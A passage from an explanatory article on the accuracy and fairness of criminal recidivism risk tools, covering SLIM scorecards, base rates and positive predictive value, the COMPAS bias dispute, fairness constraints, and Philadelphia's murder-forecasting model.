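Random forests did just as badly on murder and manslaughter, and nearly as badly on sexual violence. But the AUCs in this study describe 19 separately trained models. A random forest also gives each person a share of the trees' votes, and moving a cut-off along those shares might have produced a usable curve where changing the weights did not. The records contained some information about the rarest outcome, since ridge regression had an AUC of 0.68 on the same prisoners.

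### A scorecard

SLIM builds a table with at most eight items, each worth a whole number of points from −10 to 10. For a given pair of error weights, an optimisation program searches for the table with the smallest weighted total of errors. The study needed 342,000 of these optimisation problems, although the time per model was similar to that of random forests. For arrests of any kind, the search found this scorecard:

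| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 2 |
| Five or more earlier arrests | 2 |
| Earlier arrest for a misdemeanour | 1 |
| No earlier arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The model predicts an arrest if the total is above 1. A 22-year-old with six earlier arrests scores at least 4. A 45-year-old with five earlier arrests, all for felonies, scores 1 and is not flagged, but if one of the five had been for a misdemeanour, he would score 2 and be flagged. That is an odd way to treat a lesser offence, and Zeng and colleagues' main argument for simple models is that anyone can spot such oddities by reading the table.

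On the test group, the scorecard had a true positive rate of 76.6 percent and a false positive rate of 44.5 percent. Lasso with at most eight items had rates of 70.9 and 43.8 percent, and a small decision tree had 79.1 and 47.9 percent. Zeng and colleagues suspect that no model could do much better with these data. But SLIM was less accurate than the best method on murder and manslaughter, with an AUC of 0.62 compared with 0.70.

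### How often the flags are right

To find out how often a flag is correct, an agency has to combine the two rates with the base rate. The easiest way is to use odds:

odds that a flagged person reoffends = odds in the whole group × (true positive rate / false positive rate).

The last term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the tool is to flag a reoffender than a non-reoffender. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) gives an equivalent equation linking the false positive rate, the positive predictive value, the base rate and the share of reoffenders missed. For arrests of any kind, the odds in the whole group are 59 to 41, or 1.44, and the likelihood ratio is 1.72. Their product is 2.48, so about 71 percent of flags are correct.

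The table applies this formula to all six of the published SLIM scorecards.

| Arrest for | True positive rate | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 76.6% | 44.5% | 1.7 | 71% |
| Drugs | 85.7% | 51.1% | 1.7 | 30% |
| General violence | 76.7% | 45.4% | 1.7 | 29% |
| Domestic violence | 85.5% | 46.0% | 1.9 | 6% |
| Sexual violence | 44.3% | 17.7% | 2.5 | 7% |
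| Murder or manslaughter | 55.4% | 35.5% | 1.6 | 1% |

The first and third scorecards have almost the same error rates, but 71 percent of the first one's flags are correct, compared with 29 percent of the third's. Most of the 71 percent comes from the base rate, since flagging every prisoner would have been right 59 percent of the time.

Among 10,000 released prisoners, about 70 would be arrested for murder or manslaughter. The last scorecard would flag 39 of them and about 3,500 others. These figures are rough, because the test group contained only about 80 such arrests. The scorecard caught 55 percent of these cases in the test group, compared with 64 percent during development.

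All the scorecards except the one for sexual violence come from the middle of the curve. To catch 95 percent of people later arrested for general violence, a screening programme would have to flag about 81 percent of those who are not, assuming the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width with SLIM's AUC of 0.71. The scorecard for any offence already flags 63 percent of all prisoners. If sentencing needed "a much higher TPR", as the later passage in the paper states, courts would treat nearly everyone as high risk. The abstract of the 2017 journal version by Zeng and colleagues says only that a decision might call for a particular true positive rate or false positive rate, and does not specify which one matters in sentencing.

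### Accuracy since then

The prisoners in that study left prison more than 30 years ago, but newer models are not much more accurate. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up co-written by Rudin, covers defendants before trial in Broward County, Florida, and in Kentucky. It predicts six types of offence over six months and over two years, counting only new charges that led to a conviction. Complex models did not do significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the 12 problems. The interpretable models generally did better than COMPAS and the PSA, but models trained in one state tended to do worse in the other. An agency that borrows a model from elsewhere therefore has to measure the model's operating points again.

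Models with very few inputs also do well. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a logistic regression that uses only age and the number of earlier adult offences. It was trained on 6,214 cases from the COMPAS data, and its AUC on another 1,000 cases was 0.72.

Reviews of machine learning report a wider range. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* (2025) lists AUCs of 0.69 to 0.82 for general recidivism, 0.71 to 0.77 for violent recidivism and 0.71 to 0.73 for sexual recidivism. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 models, including some for violence in hospitals, and found AUCs from 0.50 to 0.98. Sixteen models fell between 0.70 and 0.80, and eight were higher.

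The highest figures deserve little trust. Only three of the 38 studies tested a model on data from another place or period. Half of the models had fewer than 10 recorded cases of violence for each variable, while the guidelines recommend more than 20 for machine learning. With so few cases, a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and then predict poorly for new people. Kozhevnikova and colleagues judged 31 of the studies to be at high risk of bias.

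Tools that courts already use are at the lower end. A validation in Kentucky found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 for the PSA's violence score, according to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older meta-analysis of 68 studies that found average AUCs of 0.66 for criminal offending, 0.72 for violence and 0.74 for sexual offending.

These differences are modest at the two ends of the curve, where the rule for sentencing and screening applies. If the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders follow bell curves of equal width, then at a false positive rate of 5 percent, a score with an AUC of 0.65 catches 14 percent of reoffenders and one with an AUC of 0.75 catches 24 percent. To catch 95 percent of reoffenders, the first must flag 86 percent of non-reoffenders and the second 76 percent. A score with an AUC of 0.90 would catch 57 percent of reoffenders at the high cut-off and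 flag 43 percent of non-reoffenders at the low one, but no recidivism tool in general use comes close to that AUC.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that machine learning has helped so little because it gains most from data with complicated patterns, such as text or images, while recidivism models usually work with a few facts like age, criminal history and employment. The size of the data sets may matter too. In *New paper*, a blog post about a winning entry in a US recidivism forecasting contest, Wheeler puts the contest's roughly 20,000 records at the edge of the range where regression does about as well as more complex methods.

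*Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.70 to 0.72 for a language model fine-tuned on text messages exchanged in correctional facilities. In one group, this was up to 35 percent better than a model that used only facts known before entry, which implies that the comparison model had an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than chance. The messages therefore raised a very weak model to the level that age and criminal record alone reach in the COMPAS data.

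Models with the same AUC can still disagree about individuals, so whether a prisoner counts as high risk can depend on which model the agency adopted. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines this problem in RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. The paper proposes a "lowest-risk policy", which presumably gives each person the most favourable of the competing predictions. This policy would flag only the people whom every model flags. Like a higher cut-off, it would lower both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, so it would suit sentencing better than screening.

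### The limit for rare violence

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* uses the odds formula to work out how good a tool must be before most of its flags are correct. If b is the base rate and α is the share of flags that should be right, the tool needs

likelihood ratio ≥ α/(1 − α) × (1 − b)/b.

For half of a tool's flags to be correct, its likelihood ratio (the rate at which it flags reoffenders divided by the rate at which it flags others) must be at least as large as the odds against reoffending. In most American jurisdictions, police rearrest between 2 and 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before trial. At 3 percent, the odds against are 97 to 3, so the tool needs a ratio of about 32 or higher. At 5 percent it needs at least 19, and at 1 percent at least 99.

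The paper estimates that existing tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6 at the cut-offs agencies use. In Broward County, COMPAS's high-risk category for violence included 39.6 percent of the people who later committed violent offences and 9.2 percent of those who did not, a ratio of 4.3. Under a broad definition of violence, 17.3 percent of everyone scored reoffended, so about 47 percent of the high-risk flags were correct. With the same ratio and a base rate of 3 percent, 12 percent of the flags would be correct. Recalibrating the score would not help, because it does not change how people are ranked.

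The formula follows from Bayes' theorem and applies to any method of prediction, including a judge's intuition. Whether tools can meet the requirement is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the cut-off, because the likelihood ratio rises with it. In the earlier example with an AUC of 0.70, the ratio is about 1.2 at the low cut-off, 2 at the middle one and 3.7 at the high one. A high enough cut-off would bring it to 32, but the score would then flag only about one reoffender in 50,000. The paper makes the same point about the PSA. So current tools can be right about half the people they flag for rare violence, or they can catch a useful number of people, but they cannot do both. At a 3 percent base rate, even a score with an AUC of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 5 percent would be right in only about 26 percent of the cases it flags.

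The base rate is also open to dispute, because it comes from defendants whom judges released. The ones they detained were probably more dangerous, so the rate among all defendants may be higher. A higher rate would lower the likelihood ratio that a tool needs, which would make the paper's analysis less conservative, not more conservative as it claims. The paper's stronger reply is that doubling the rate from 3 to 6 percent still leaves a required likelihood ratio of about 16. However, *The key role of base rates* (2025) reports that recidivism has fallen in many countries over recent decades, and a lower base rate raises the required ratio.

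The 50 percent target comes from an analogy with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", and the cost formula does not require it. An agency that considers a missed case 10 times as bad as a false positive will act on a 9 percent risk, so it may accept flags that are right 12 percent of the time. How much the limit matters therefore depends largely on what happens to the people flagged, and it is a much stronger objection to detaining them than to offering them treatment.

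The easiest way around the limit is to predict a more common outcome. Between 20 and 30 percent of released defendants are rearrested for any offence, so predicting that requires a likelihood ratio of only 2.3 to 4, but a judge who reads "high risk" as a warning of violence would be misled. Another way is to score a group with a higher base rate. For general violence among the prisoners released in 1994, a ratio of 4.2 would be enough.

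Better information would help too, although *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* considers criminal records unlikely to supply it and opposes more invasive data collection. A second assessment could provide some of it. If two tests make their errors independently, their likelihood ratios multiply, so ratios of 4 and 8 together give 32. *Comparing conventional and machine learning approaches to risk assessment*, a study of domestic abuse cases, similarly recommends ranking calls to the police by criminal history, then using a more sensitive instrument to separate the true positives from the false ones. The existing risk questionnaire could not be that second instrument, because its answers added little once the model had two years of criminal history.

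## What the error rates count, and for whom

A tool's error rates depend on police and court records of who reoffended. In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica tested COMPAS on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and counted people as reoffenders if public records showed a new arrest within two years. The count left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, according to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, but it included misdemeanours such as driving with an expired licence, according to its *Machine Bias*. The journalists linked scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and when they checked 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the links were wrong. The economist Matias Barenstein, who reanalysed the data in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, was unsure whether a new arrest outside Florida would show up.

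A false positive in these data is a flagged person with no new arrest on file. That person may not have reoffended, but may also have reoffended without being arrested or spent the follow-up period in prison. Some people counted as reoffenders were arrested but had done nothing wrong.

### How the record distorts the rates

The earlier example of 1,000 people shows how far recorded rates can differ from true ones. At the middle cut-off, the tool flags 117 of the 200 people who reoffend and 240 of the 800 who do not. The table gives the rates an analyst would calculate from various faulty records. The sizes of the faults are invented.

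| What happens | Recorded true positive rate | Recorded false positive rate | Recorded positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is correct | 59% | 30% | 33% |
| Police catch only half of the reoffenders | 59% | 33% | 16% |
| Police arrest 40 innocent people, whatever their score | 54% | 30% | 36% |
| Police arrest 40 innocent people, all of them flagged | 65% | 26% | 44% |
| Courts lock up half of the flagged people, and the analyst leaves them out | 41% | 18% | 33% |
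| Courts lock up half of the flagged people, and the analyst counts them as non-reoffenders | 41% | 35% | 16% |
| Supervision stops a quarter of the flagged reoffenders from offending | 51% | 32% | 25% |

People who reoffend but are never arrested count as non-reoffenders. A correct flag on one of them looks like a false positive, and a miss looks like a correct decision. Such cases must be common. *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in 2015. The share of offenders who escape arrest is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because someone who commits ten burglaries can be caught for any of them.

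If an offender's score doesn't affect the chance of being caught, the recorded true positive rate is correct, because caught and uncaught offenders have similar scores. The recorded false positive rate rises, because uncaught offenders, who tend to have high scores, are counted as non-reoffenders. The rise is small when few people offend, but in a group where half do, the same fault would raise the rate from 30 to about 40 percent. Police may, however, find it easier to catch people with long records, who tend to have high scores. If they caught 60 percent of the flagged offenders and 30 percent of the others, the recorded true positive rate would be 74 percent instead of the true 59.

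**Wrongful arrests.** Wrongful arrests spread evenly over the group lower the recorded true positive rate, because they add people with ordinary scores to those recorded as reoffenders. Wrongful arrests of flagged people, which can happen when police act on the score itself, make the tool look better on every measure. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) describes a Chicago police list meant to predict who would be involved in gun violence, as a victim or a perpetrator. Officers allegedly used it as an informal list of suspects, and researchers found that it predicted who would be arrested rather than who would be involved in shootings.

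Someone who spends the follow-up period in prison has little chance to reoffend, so the data can't show whether he would have. Analysts can leave such people out, which lowers both error rates if most of them had high scores, or count them as non-reoffenders, which makes correct flags look like false positives. ProPublica counted people as non-reoffenders only if they had spent two years outside jail and prison. Barenstein estimates that this removed roughly a tenth of the non-reoffenders whom the county scored in 2013, and closer to 30 percent of those it scored just before April 2014. The people removed probably had higher scores than average, in which case the published false positive rates are slightly too low.

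ProPublica did not apply the same rule to reoffenders. Its records ended in the spring of 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had two full years of follow-up. The journalists dropped the non-reoffenders scored after that date but kept 998 people who had already reoffended. When Barenstein removed them, the base rate fell from 45 to 36 percent and the positive predictive value from 61 to 52 percent. The false positive rate stayed at 32 percent because it is calculated only from non-reoffenders. The true positive rate stayed at 63 percent because the extra reoffenders had about the same scores as the others.

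**People whom supervision keeps from offending.** If a high score leads to close supervision that prevents someone from offending, the record shows a false positive, so effective supervision makes the tool look less accurate. Custody can have the opposite effect if it makes people more likely to offend later, for example because they lose their jobs. The flag then helps to cause the reoffending that seems to confirm it. To separate a tool's accuracy from the effects of its own decisions, an agency needs to know what would have happened to flagged people without those decisions. It could compare flagged people who received the measure with similar ones who did not, preferably by assigning the measure at random.

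### Whether a 40 percent forecast can be false

Some people object that a probability cannot be a false positive. If a tool gives 100 people a 40 percent risk and 60 of them do not reoffend, its forecasts were exactly right. On this view, calling those 60 cases errors mistakes a 40 percent risk for a prediction that the person will reoffend, and forecasts should be judged by their calibration.

This is right about the forecast, but a court must also decide whom to detain. If it detains all 100 people, it detains 60 who would not have reoffended, and if it releases them all, it releases 40 who will. Even perfectly calibrated forecasts cannot prevent these decision errors. Under the cost formula, an agency that considers a miss twice as bad as a false positive has a cut-off of 33 percent, so it would flag all 100 people while expecting to be wrong about 60 of them. The false positive rate is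 the share of people who would not have reoffended that such a policy flags.

A high false positive rate is therefore weak evidence of a bad forecast. Two groups can have different false positive rates even when the risk forecasts are perfect and the agency treats people with the same risk alike. Suppose everybody has a risk of either 20 or 60 percent and the agency flags those at 60. Half of group A and a quarter of group B are at 60 percent.

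| Per 100 people | Base rate | People flagged | Positive predictive value | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 50 | 60% | 75% | 33% |
| Group B | 30% | 25 | 60% | 50% | 14% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as a similar person in group B, only because more people in group A have a 60 percent risk. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson, whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, thinks there are good reasons to worry about such differences. But she argues that the worry applies to any policy that restricts liberty based on risk, whether a statistical tool or a judge estimates that risk.

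### The COMPAS dispute

Courts have used COMPAS at sentencing, as in the Wisconsin case *State v. Loomis*, but Broward County used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 and analysed 7,214 pretrial defendants. To calculate error rates, it counted both medium and high scores (5 to 10) as high risk, because Northpointe's user guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in these scores than in low ones.

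| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because it rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. It also rated white defendants who did reoffend as low risk more often than Black ones. The journalists found a similar disparity in a 2006 study of 532 men on a work-release programme, in which the LSI-R wrongly classified 42.7 percent of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7 percent of white men.

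Northpointe replied that COMPAS had about the same positive predictive value and accuracy for both groups. Three other researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, reported that the scores were calibrated by race, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. These replies take the point of view of a judge, who sees a score and wants to know what it means. ProPublica took that of a defendant who will not reoffend and wants to know the chance that the tool will flag him anyway.

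Chouldechova proved that no tool can satisfy both sides when the base rates differ. Her proof uses an equation equivalent to the odds formula. With b for the base rate and PPV for the positive predictive value, it is

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × true positive rate.

With ProPublica's figures, the false positive rate is 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 45 percent for Black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 23 percent for white defendants. If the positive predictive value and the true positive rate were the same in both groups, only the first term would differ, and Black defendants' false positive rate would be 1.6 times that of white defendants instead of the actual 1.9 times. The false positive rates could then be equal only if the tool never flagged a non-reoffender or flagged nobody.

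At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for the scores themselves. If calibrated scores are imperfect and two groups have different base rates, the groups cannot match on both the average score of reoffenders and the average score of non-reoffenders.

Correcting ProPublica's data does not settle the dispute. In Barenstein's corrected version, the base rates are 43 percent for Black defendants and 30 percent for white ones, and the false positive rates are unchanged. The positive predictive values become 55 and 49 percent, so Northpointe's claim of near equality looks a little weaker. The remaining faults in the record may matter more. Chouldechova warns that comparisons can mislead if police catch offenders at different rates in different groups. If both groups offended equally often but police caught a larger share of Black offenders, more of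 the white defendants recorded as non-reoffenders would be undetected offenders. This would raise the recorded white false positive rate, so the true gap would be wider than the recorded one.

### What the gap costs defendants

The effect on defendants depends on what a flag does to them. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives the maximum penalty in the permitted range to people flagged as high risk and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups is

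(maximum − minimum) × (difference in false positive rates).

If penalties range from no prison to 12 months, the 21-point gap in false positive rates in Broward County means that Black non-reoffenders would serve 2.6 months more on average than white ones. Among reoffenders, the gap in true positive rates means that Black defendants would serve 2.4 months more on average. If a flag brings help instead of a penalty, the same formula gives the average advantage to Black defendants.

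A policy without a cut-off does not avoid this disparity. Chouldechova also simulated sentences that rise steadily with each point of the COMPAS score, using penalty ranges from Pennsylvania's guidelines. Black defendants again received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome, except for the most serious charges, where the samples were small.

Much of the gap in false positives between Black and white defendants comes from age and criminal record. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

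### The gap at other cut-offs

Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off too low and suggested flagging only scores from 8 to 10. Chouldechova calculated the error rates at every possible cut-off and found a substantial gap between Black and white defendants at that one too. ProPublica had also tested the higher cut-off and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were three times as likely as white ones to be flagged, compared with about twice as likely at the original cut-off.

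The ratio grows because a high cut-off flags only the top end of each group's scores. The table models the scores of Black and white non-reoffenders as bell curves of equal width, placed to match the two rates ProPublica published. Real COMPAS scores are not bell-shaped, but the top row matches ProPublica's threefold figure.

| Cut-off | White false positive rate | Black false positive rate | Difference in points | Ratio |
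|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5% | 15% | 10 | 2.9 |
| ProPublica's (scores 5 to 10) | 23% | 45% | 21 | 1.9 |
| Lower | 50% | 72% | 22 | 1.4 |
| Very low | 80% | 92% | 12 | 1.2 |

Whether the gap grows or shrinks as the cut-off rises therefore depends on the measure. A sentencing court that follows the rule and chooses a high cut-off would wrongly flag fewer people in both groups, and the difference between the groups would be smaller, but a larger share of the people it wrongly flagged would be Black. The penalty formula uses the difference in percentage points, so that difference is the better guide to the total harm as long as the penalty stays the same. But the penalty may change with the cut-off. If a flag added 24 months at the high cut-off, wrong flags would lengthen Black non-reoffenders' sentences by an average of 2.3 months more than white non-reoffenders', compared with 1.3 months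 more if a flag added six months at ProPublica's cut-off.

Chouldechova also objected to the higher cut-off by citing estimates, one of them from Philadelphia, that a missed reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. By the cost formula, these ratios imply cut-offs of 28 percent risk or lower, so an agency that accepts them should flag many people. A court that gives more weight to false positives could reasonably disagree.

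### One cut-off or several

An agency could make the false positive rates equal by setting a higher cut-off for the group with the higher rate. According to Chouldechova, matching those rates while also keeping the positive predictive values equal would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent in ProPublica's data. Letting the predictive values differ allows a much wider choice of error rates, and she thinks it may be the best approach in some cases.

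The same bell curves give a rough idea of what separate cut-offs would do in Broward County. Lowering the Black false positive rate to 23 percent would require raising the cut-off for Black defendants until it caught only about 50 percent of Black reoffenders, close to the 51 percent of white reoffenders caught in the corrected data. Both error rates would then be nearly equal between the two groups. Among the 3,139 Black defendants in that data, about 385 fewer would be wrongly flagged and about 300 more reoffenders would be missed. The positive predictive value would be about 61 percent for Black defendants and 49 percent for white ones.

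The case for a single cut-off starts from the cost formula, in which the cut-off depends only on the harm each error does. If a Black and a white defendant have the same risk, and an error would do the same harm in both cases, they should get the same decision. With separate cut-offs, a court might detain a white defendant while releasing a Black defendant who is more likely to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, whose work Cofone and Khern-am-nuai set out to answer, argued that meeting common definitions of fairness means giving up some public safety. In the Broward example, about 44 percent of the people whose classification changed would go on to be rearrested, so the change would increase total harm for any agency that considers a miss more than 1.3 times as bad as a false positive.

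This argument depends on the same score meaning the same risk in every group, but it does not mean the same risk for men and women. In ProPublica's data, 61.2 percent of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women rated high-risk. Treating people with equal risk equally would therefore require a higher score cut-off for women, or a separate scale. Northpointe sold a scale for women, but Broward County did not use it.

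Biased arrests raise the same problem for race, and they are the best argument for separate cut-offs. If police catch 60 percent of Black offenders and 40 percent of white offenders, a 30 percent risk of rearrest means a 50 percent risk of offending for a Black defendant and a 75 percent risk for a white one. A single cut-off for rearrest would then hold Black defendants to a stricter standard than white ones. The calibration check that Flores and colleagues carried out could not detect this, because it also uses arrests. But to correct the cut-offs, an agency would need to know how much the catch rates differ, and nobody has a reliable count of who commits crimes.

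Error rates can also be equal for whole groups but unequal for subgroups within them. An early version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* points out that Black and white defendants with similar records could still have different false positive rates, so an agency would have to decide how finely to divide people before balancing error rates.

In the United States, a cut-off that depends on race also faces a legal obstacle, because it classifies people by race and courts rarely allow governments to do that. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that some lawyers worry that even correcting a model for social bias could count as illegal affirmative action under the Supreme Court's current doctrine. They think fairness methods can avoid the problem, and cite the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, who argues that a developer may use race to decide which other facts a model should include. That defence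 would not cover separate cut-offs, because these apply race directly to each defendant. Disparate impact doctrine, which restricts policies with unequal effects, offers defendants limited help because it covers only some fields, such as employment, housing and lending.

### What equal treatment costs

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reject the idea that greater fairness leads to more crime. Using ProPublica's data, they estimated how race affects COMPAS scores, trained a model on those scores, and then constrained similar models to treat Black people and others more equally.

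The estimate is based on 60,789 score records, about a third of them for each of the three COMPAS scales (recidivism, violence and failure to appear). After matching or reweighting people so that Black people and others were alike in other respects, they found that Black people received scores 12 to 19 percent higher. They describe this as the causal effect of race, with criminal history held constant. But their list of variables includes age, sex, marital status and custody status, among others, and no count of earlier arrests. Since criminal record explains part of the gap in Chouldechova's analysis, it probably explains part of this one too.

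Cofone and Khern-am-nuai next trained a logistic regression on the data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original data and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. They conclude that such models amplify bias. Much of the increase may have a simpler cause. A model that gives each person the more likely label turns a moderate difference in probability into a difference between yes and no, so it tends to exaggerate differences between groups of any kind.

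The fairness experiments used two constraints. Demographic parity requires the tool to flag the same share of each group, and equalized odds requires equal true and false positive rates across groups. The researchers trained a series of models under each constraint and compared the most accurate with a fairer one. They checked the results on defendants with two years of follow-up, using corrected data on 6,216 people. They counted a low-risk rating as the positive outcome, so their "false positives" are missed reoffenders. The table gives their counts converted to the usual meaning, for 621 Black people and 623 others.

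| Model | Group | People flagged | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate, first experiment | Black | 218 | 59% | 18% |
| | Others | 82 | 31% | 6% |
| With demographic parity | Black | 14 | 5% | 1% |
| | Others | 9 | 4% | 0.2% |
| Most accurate, second experiment | Black | 296 | 76% | 27% |
| | Others | 135 | 50% | 10% |
| With equalized odds | Black | 156 | 49% | 8% |
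| | Others | 63 | 28% | 3% |

The model with demographic parity treats the groups almost equally because it flags almost nobody, so a court could get much the same result by not using the score. The model sits near the lower left corner of the ROC curve, where any tool would have equal error rates. It wrongly flags 87 fewer people but misses 190 more reoffenders. Among Black defendants, it misses 250 of the 262 who were rearrested.

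The model with equalized odds is more useful, although its error rates are still far from equal. It wrongly flags 102 fewer people and misses 110 more reoffenders. The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 17 to 5 percentage points, but the ratio stays at nearly three to one, as expected when the cut-off is raised for everybody. Judged by recorded rearrests, the change is worthwhile only for an agency that considers a false positive at least slightly worse than a miss.

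Cofone and Khern-am-nuai answer that the extra misses are not a real harm, because rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. They cite a meta-analysis that found Black suspects more likely to be arrested than white suspects, and figures that put Black people at 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of people who use illegal drugs. They argue that a fairness constraint does not reduce safety if it removes no more than this bias. They accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but they do not measure the bias in arrests well enough to show that theirs does not.

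They also treat two kinds of bias as one. If police arrest innocent Black people, some of the people counted as missed reoffenders did nothing wrong, and releasing them is harmless. If police instead catch a larger share of Black offenders than of white offenders, the Black people they catch did offend, and the data leave out white offenders who escaped arrest. This second kind of bias is a reason to set different cut-offs for the two groups, but it does not make the offences of the people released less harmful.

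The type of offence also matters. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that courts care about violent crime, so it matters little if a model misses someone later arrested for drug possession. This is their best point, but their experiments count rearrests of every kind and do not show how many of the 190 additional people missed under demographic parity were arrested for violence.

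## Screening: when a low cut-off is justified

The case for a low cut-off in screening rests on three premises:

- Missing a dangerous person does great harm.
- A flag does little harm to the person flagged, and may help, because it leads to services or closer supervision and not to punishment.
- A more careful assessment follows and corrects the mistakes of the first sorting.

If all three hold, an agency should accept many false positives to avoid one missed reoffender. But each is a factual claim that can be true of one programme and false of another. Three agencies relied on at least one of them: the probation department in Philadelphia, the police in Durham, England, and the state of Virginia, which screens sex offenders for confinement after prison.

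### A murder forecast in Philadelphia

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to help it forecast murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and most officers had 150 to 200 cases, so a typical probationer reported once a month for a short talk. In 2006 the department's clients made up over 22 percent of the people arrested for murder in the city and 16 percent of the murder victims. The department wanted to pick out a small group for a special unit.

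In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) used data on over 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004 to predict whether prosecutors would charge the person with murder or attempted murder within two years. They trained a random forest on 30,000 of the cases, of which 322, or 1.1 percent, led to such a charge.

Before building the model, the researchers asked officials how bad each kind of error would be. Officials thought a miss would be very bad, but a false positive did not trouble them much, since its main downside was extra services, which might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, officials agreed that a miss was about 10 times as bad as a false positive.

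The table shows how the model did on 33,190 cases that it had not seen in training.

| | Murder or attempted murder charge | No such charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |

The true positive rate was 43 percent and the false positive rate was 7 percent. About one in 16 flagged people faced a charge, compared with one in 96 in the whole group. Fewer than half of the murders in Philadelphia seem to lead to an arrest, so some of the 2,193 false positives may have killed or tried to kill someone without being caught.

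This is far below the high true positive rate that the rule recommends for screening. To catch 95 percent of the people later charged, the department would have had to flag about 63 percent of everyone else, assuming bell curves of equal spread fitted to these results. When the outcome is this rare, a programme can keep the flagged group manageable only by missing most of the cases.

Berk and colleagues compared their random forest with an ordinary logistic regression, which flagged two people out of 30,000 and caught one of the 322. *Forecasting Murder Within a Population of Probationers and Parolees*, a Bureau of Justice Assistance digest for policymakers, repeats the comparison in favour of machine learning. The comparison is unfair because the researchers had weighted the random forest against misses, whereas the regression apparently used the standard cut-off of 50 percent, and hardly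 anyone's risk of a murder charge is that high. A regression with a much lower cut-off would have flagged more people and caught more of the 322, though perhaps not as many as the forest did.

### What the ten-to-one ratio measured

Berk and colleagues built the officials' ratio into the model by changing how often each tree sampled people with and without a murder charge. No exact formula links these sampling rates to the resulting errors, so they adjusted the rates by trial and error. They stopped when the training results showed 1,764 false positives and 185 misses, a ratio of 9.5, which they considered very close to the target. In the test sample, the ratio was 11.

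But officials had stated a cost ratio, whereas 9.5 is a ratio of error counts. If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false positive, the 2,193 false positives and 198 misses in the test sample have a weighted total of 2,193 + 10 × 198 = 4,173. Flagging nobody would have missed all 345 cases, for a total of 10 × 345 = 3,450, so by the officials' own estimate the department would have done better without the forecast.

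If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false positive, the cost formula gives a cut-off of 9 percent risk. With the same bell curves, that cut-off would flag about 340 people instead of 2,340, and catch about 50 of the 345 people charged. The researchers' cut-off corresponds to a risk of about 3 percent, which treats a miss as roughly 30 times as bad as a false positive. That ratio may be reasonable when a miss is a murder and a false positive means some unnecessary therapy and a few extra appointments, but it is not the ratio that officials gave.

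Berk and colleagues stress that the forecast was meant to direct scarce resources, not to decide who should go back to prison. They accept that many people would think this cut-off produces far too many false positives to justify punishment or extra restraint. Even so, Philadelphia's judges asked to see the forecasts when deciding on bail, where a flag that is wrong 94 times out of 100 could help to keep someone in jail.

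### How staffing set the cut-off

The department later adopted a broader forecast and has used it to sort every new case since 2009. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes its three versions, all random forests. A person counted as high risk if the model predicted a charge for murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. People predicted to commit only less serious offences counted as moderate risk, and those predicted to commit none counted as low risk.

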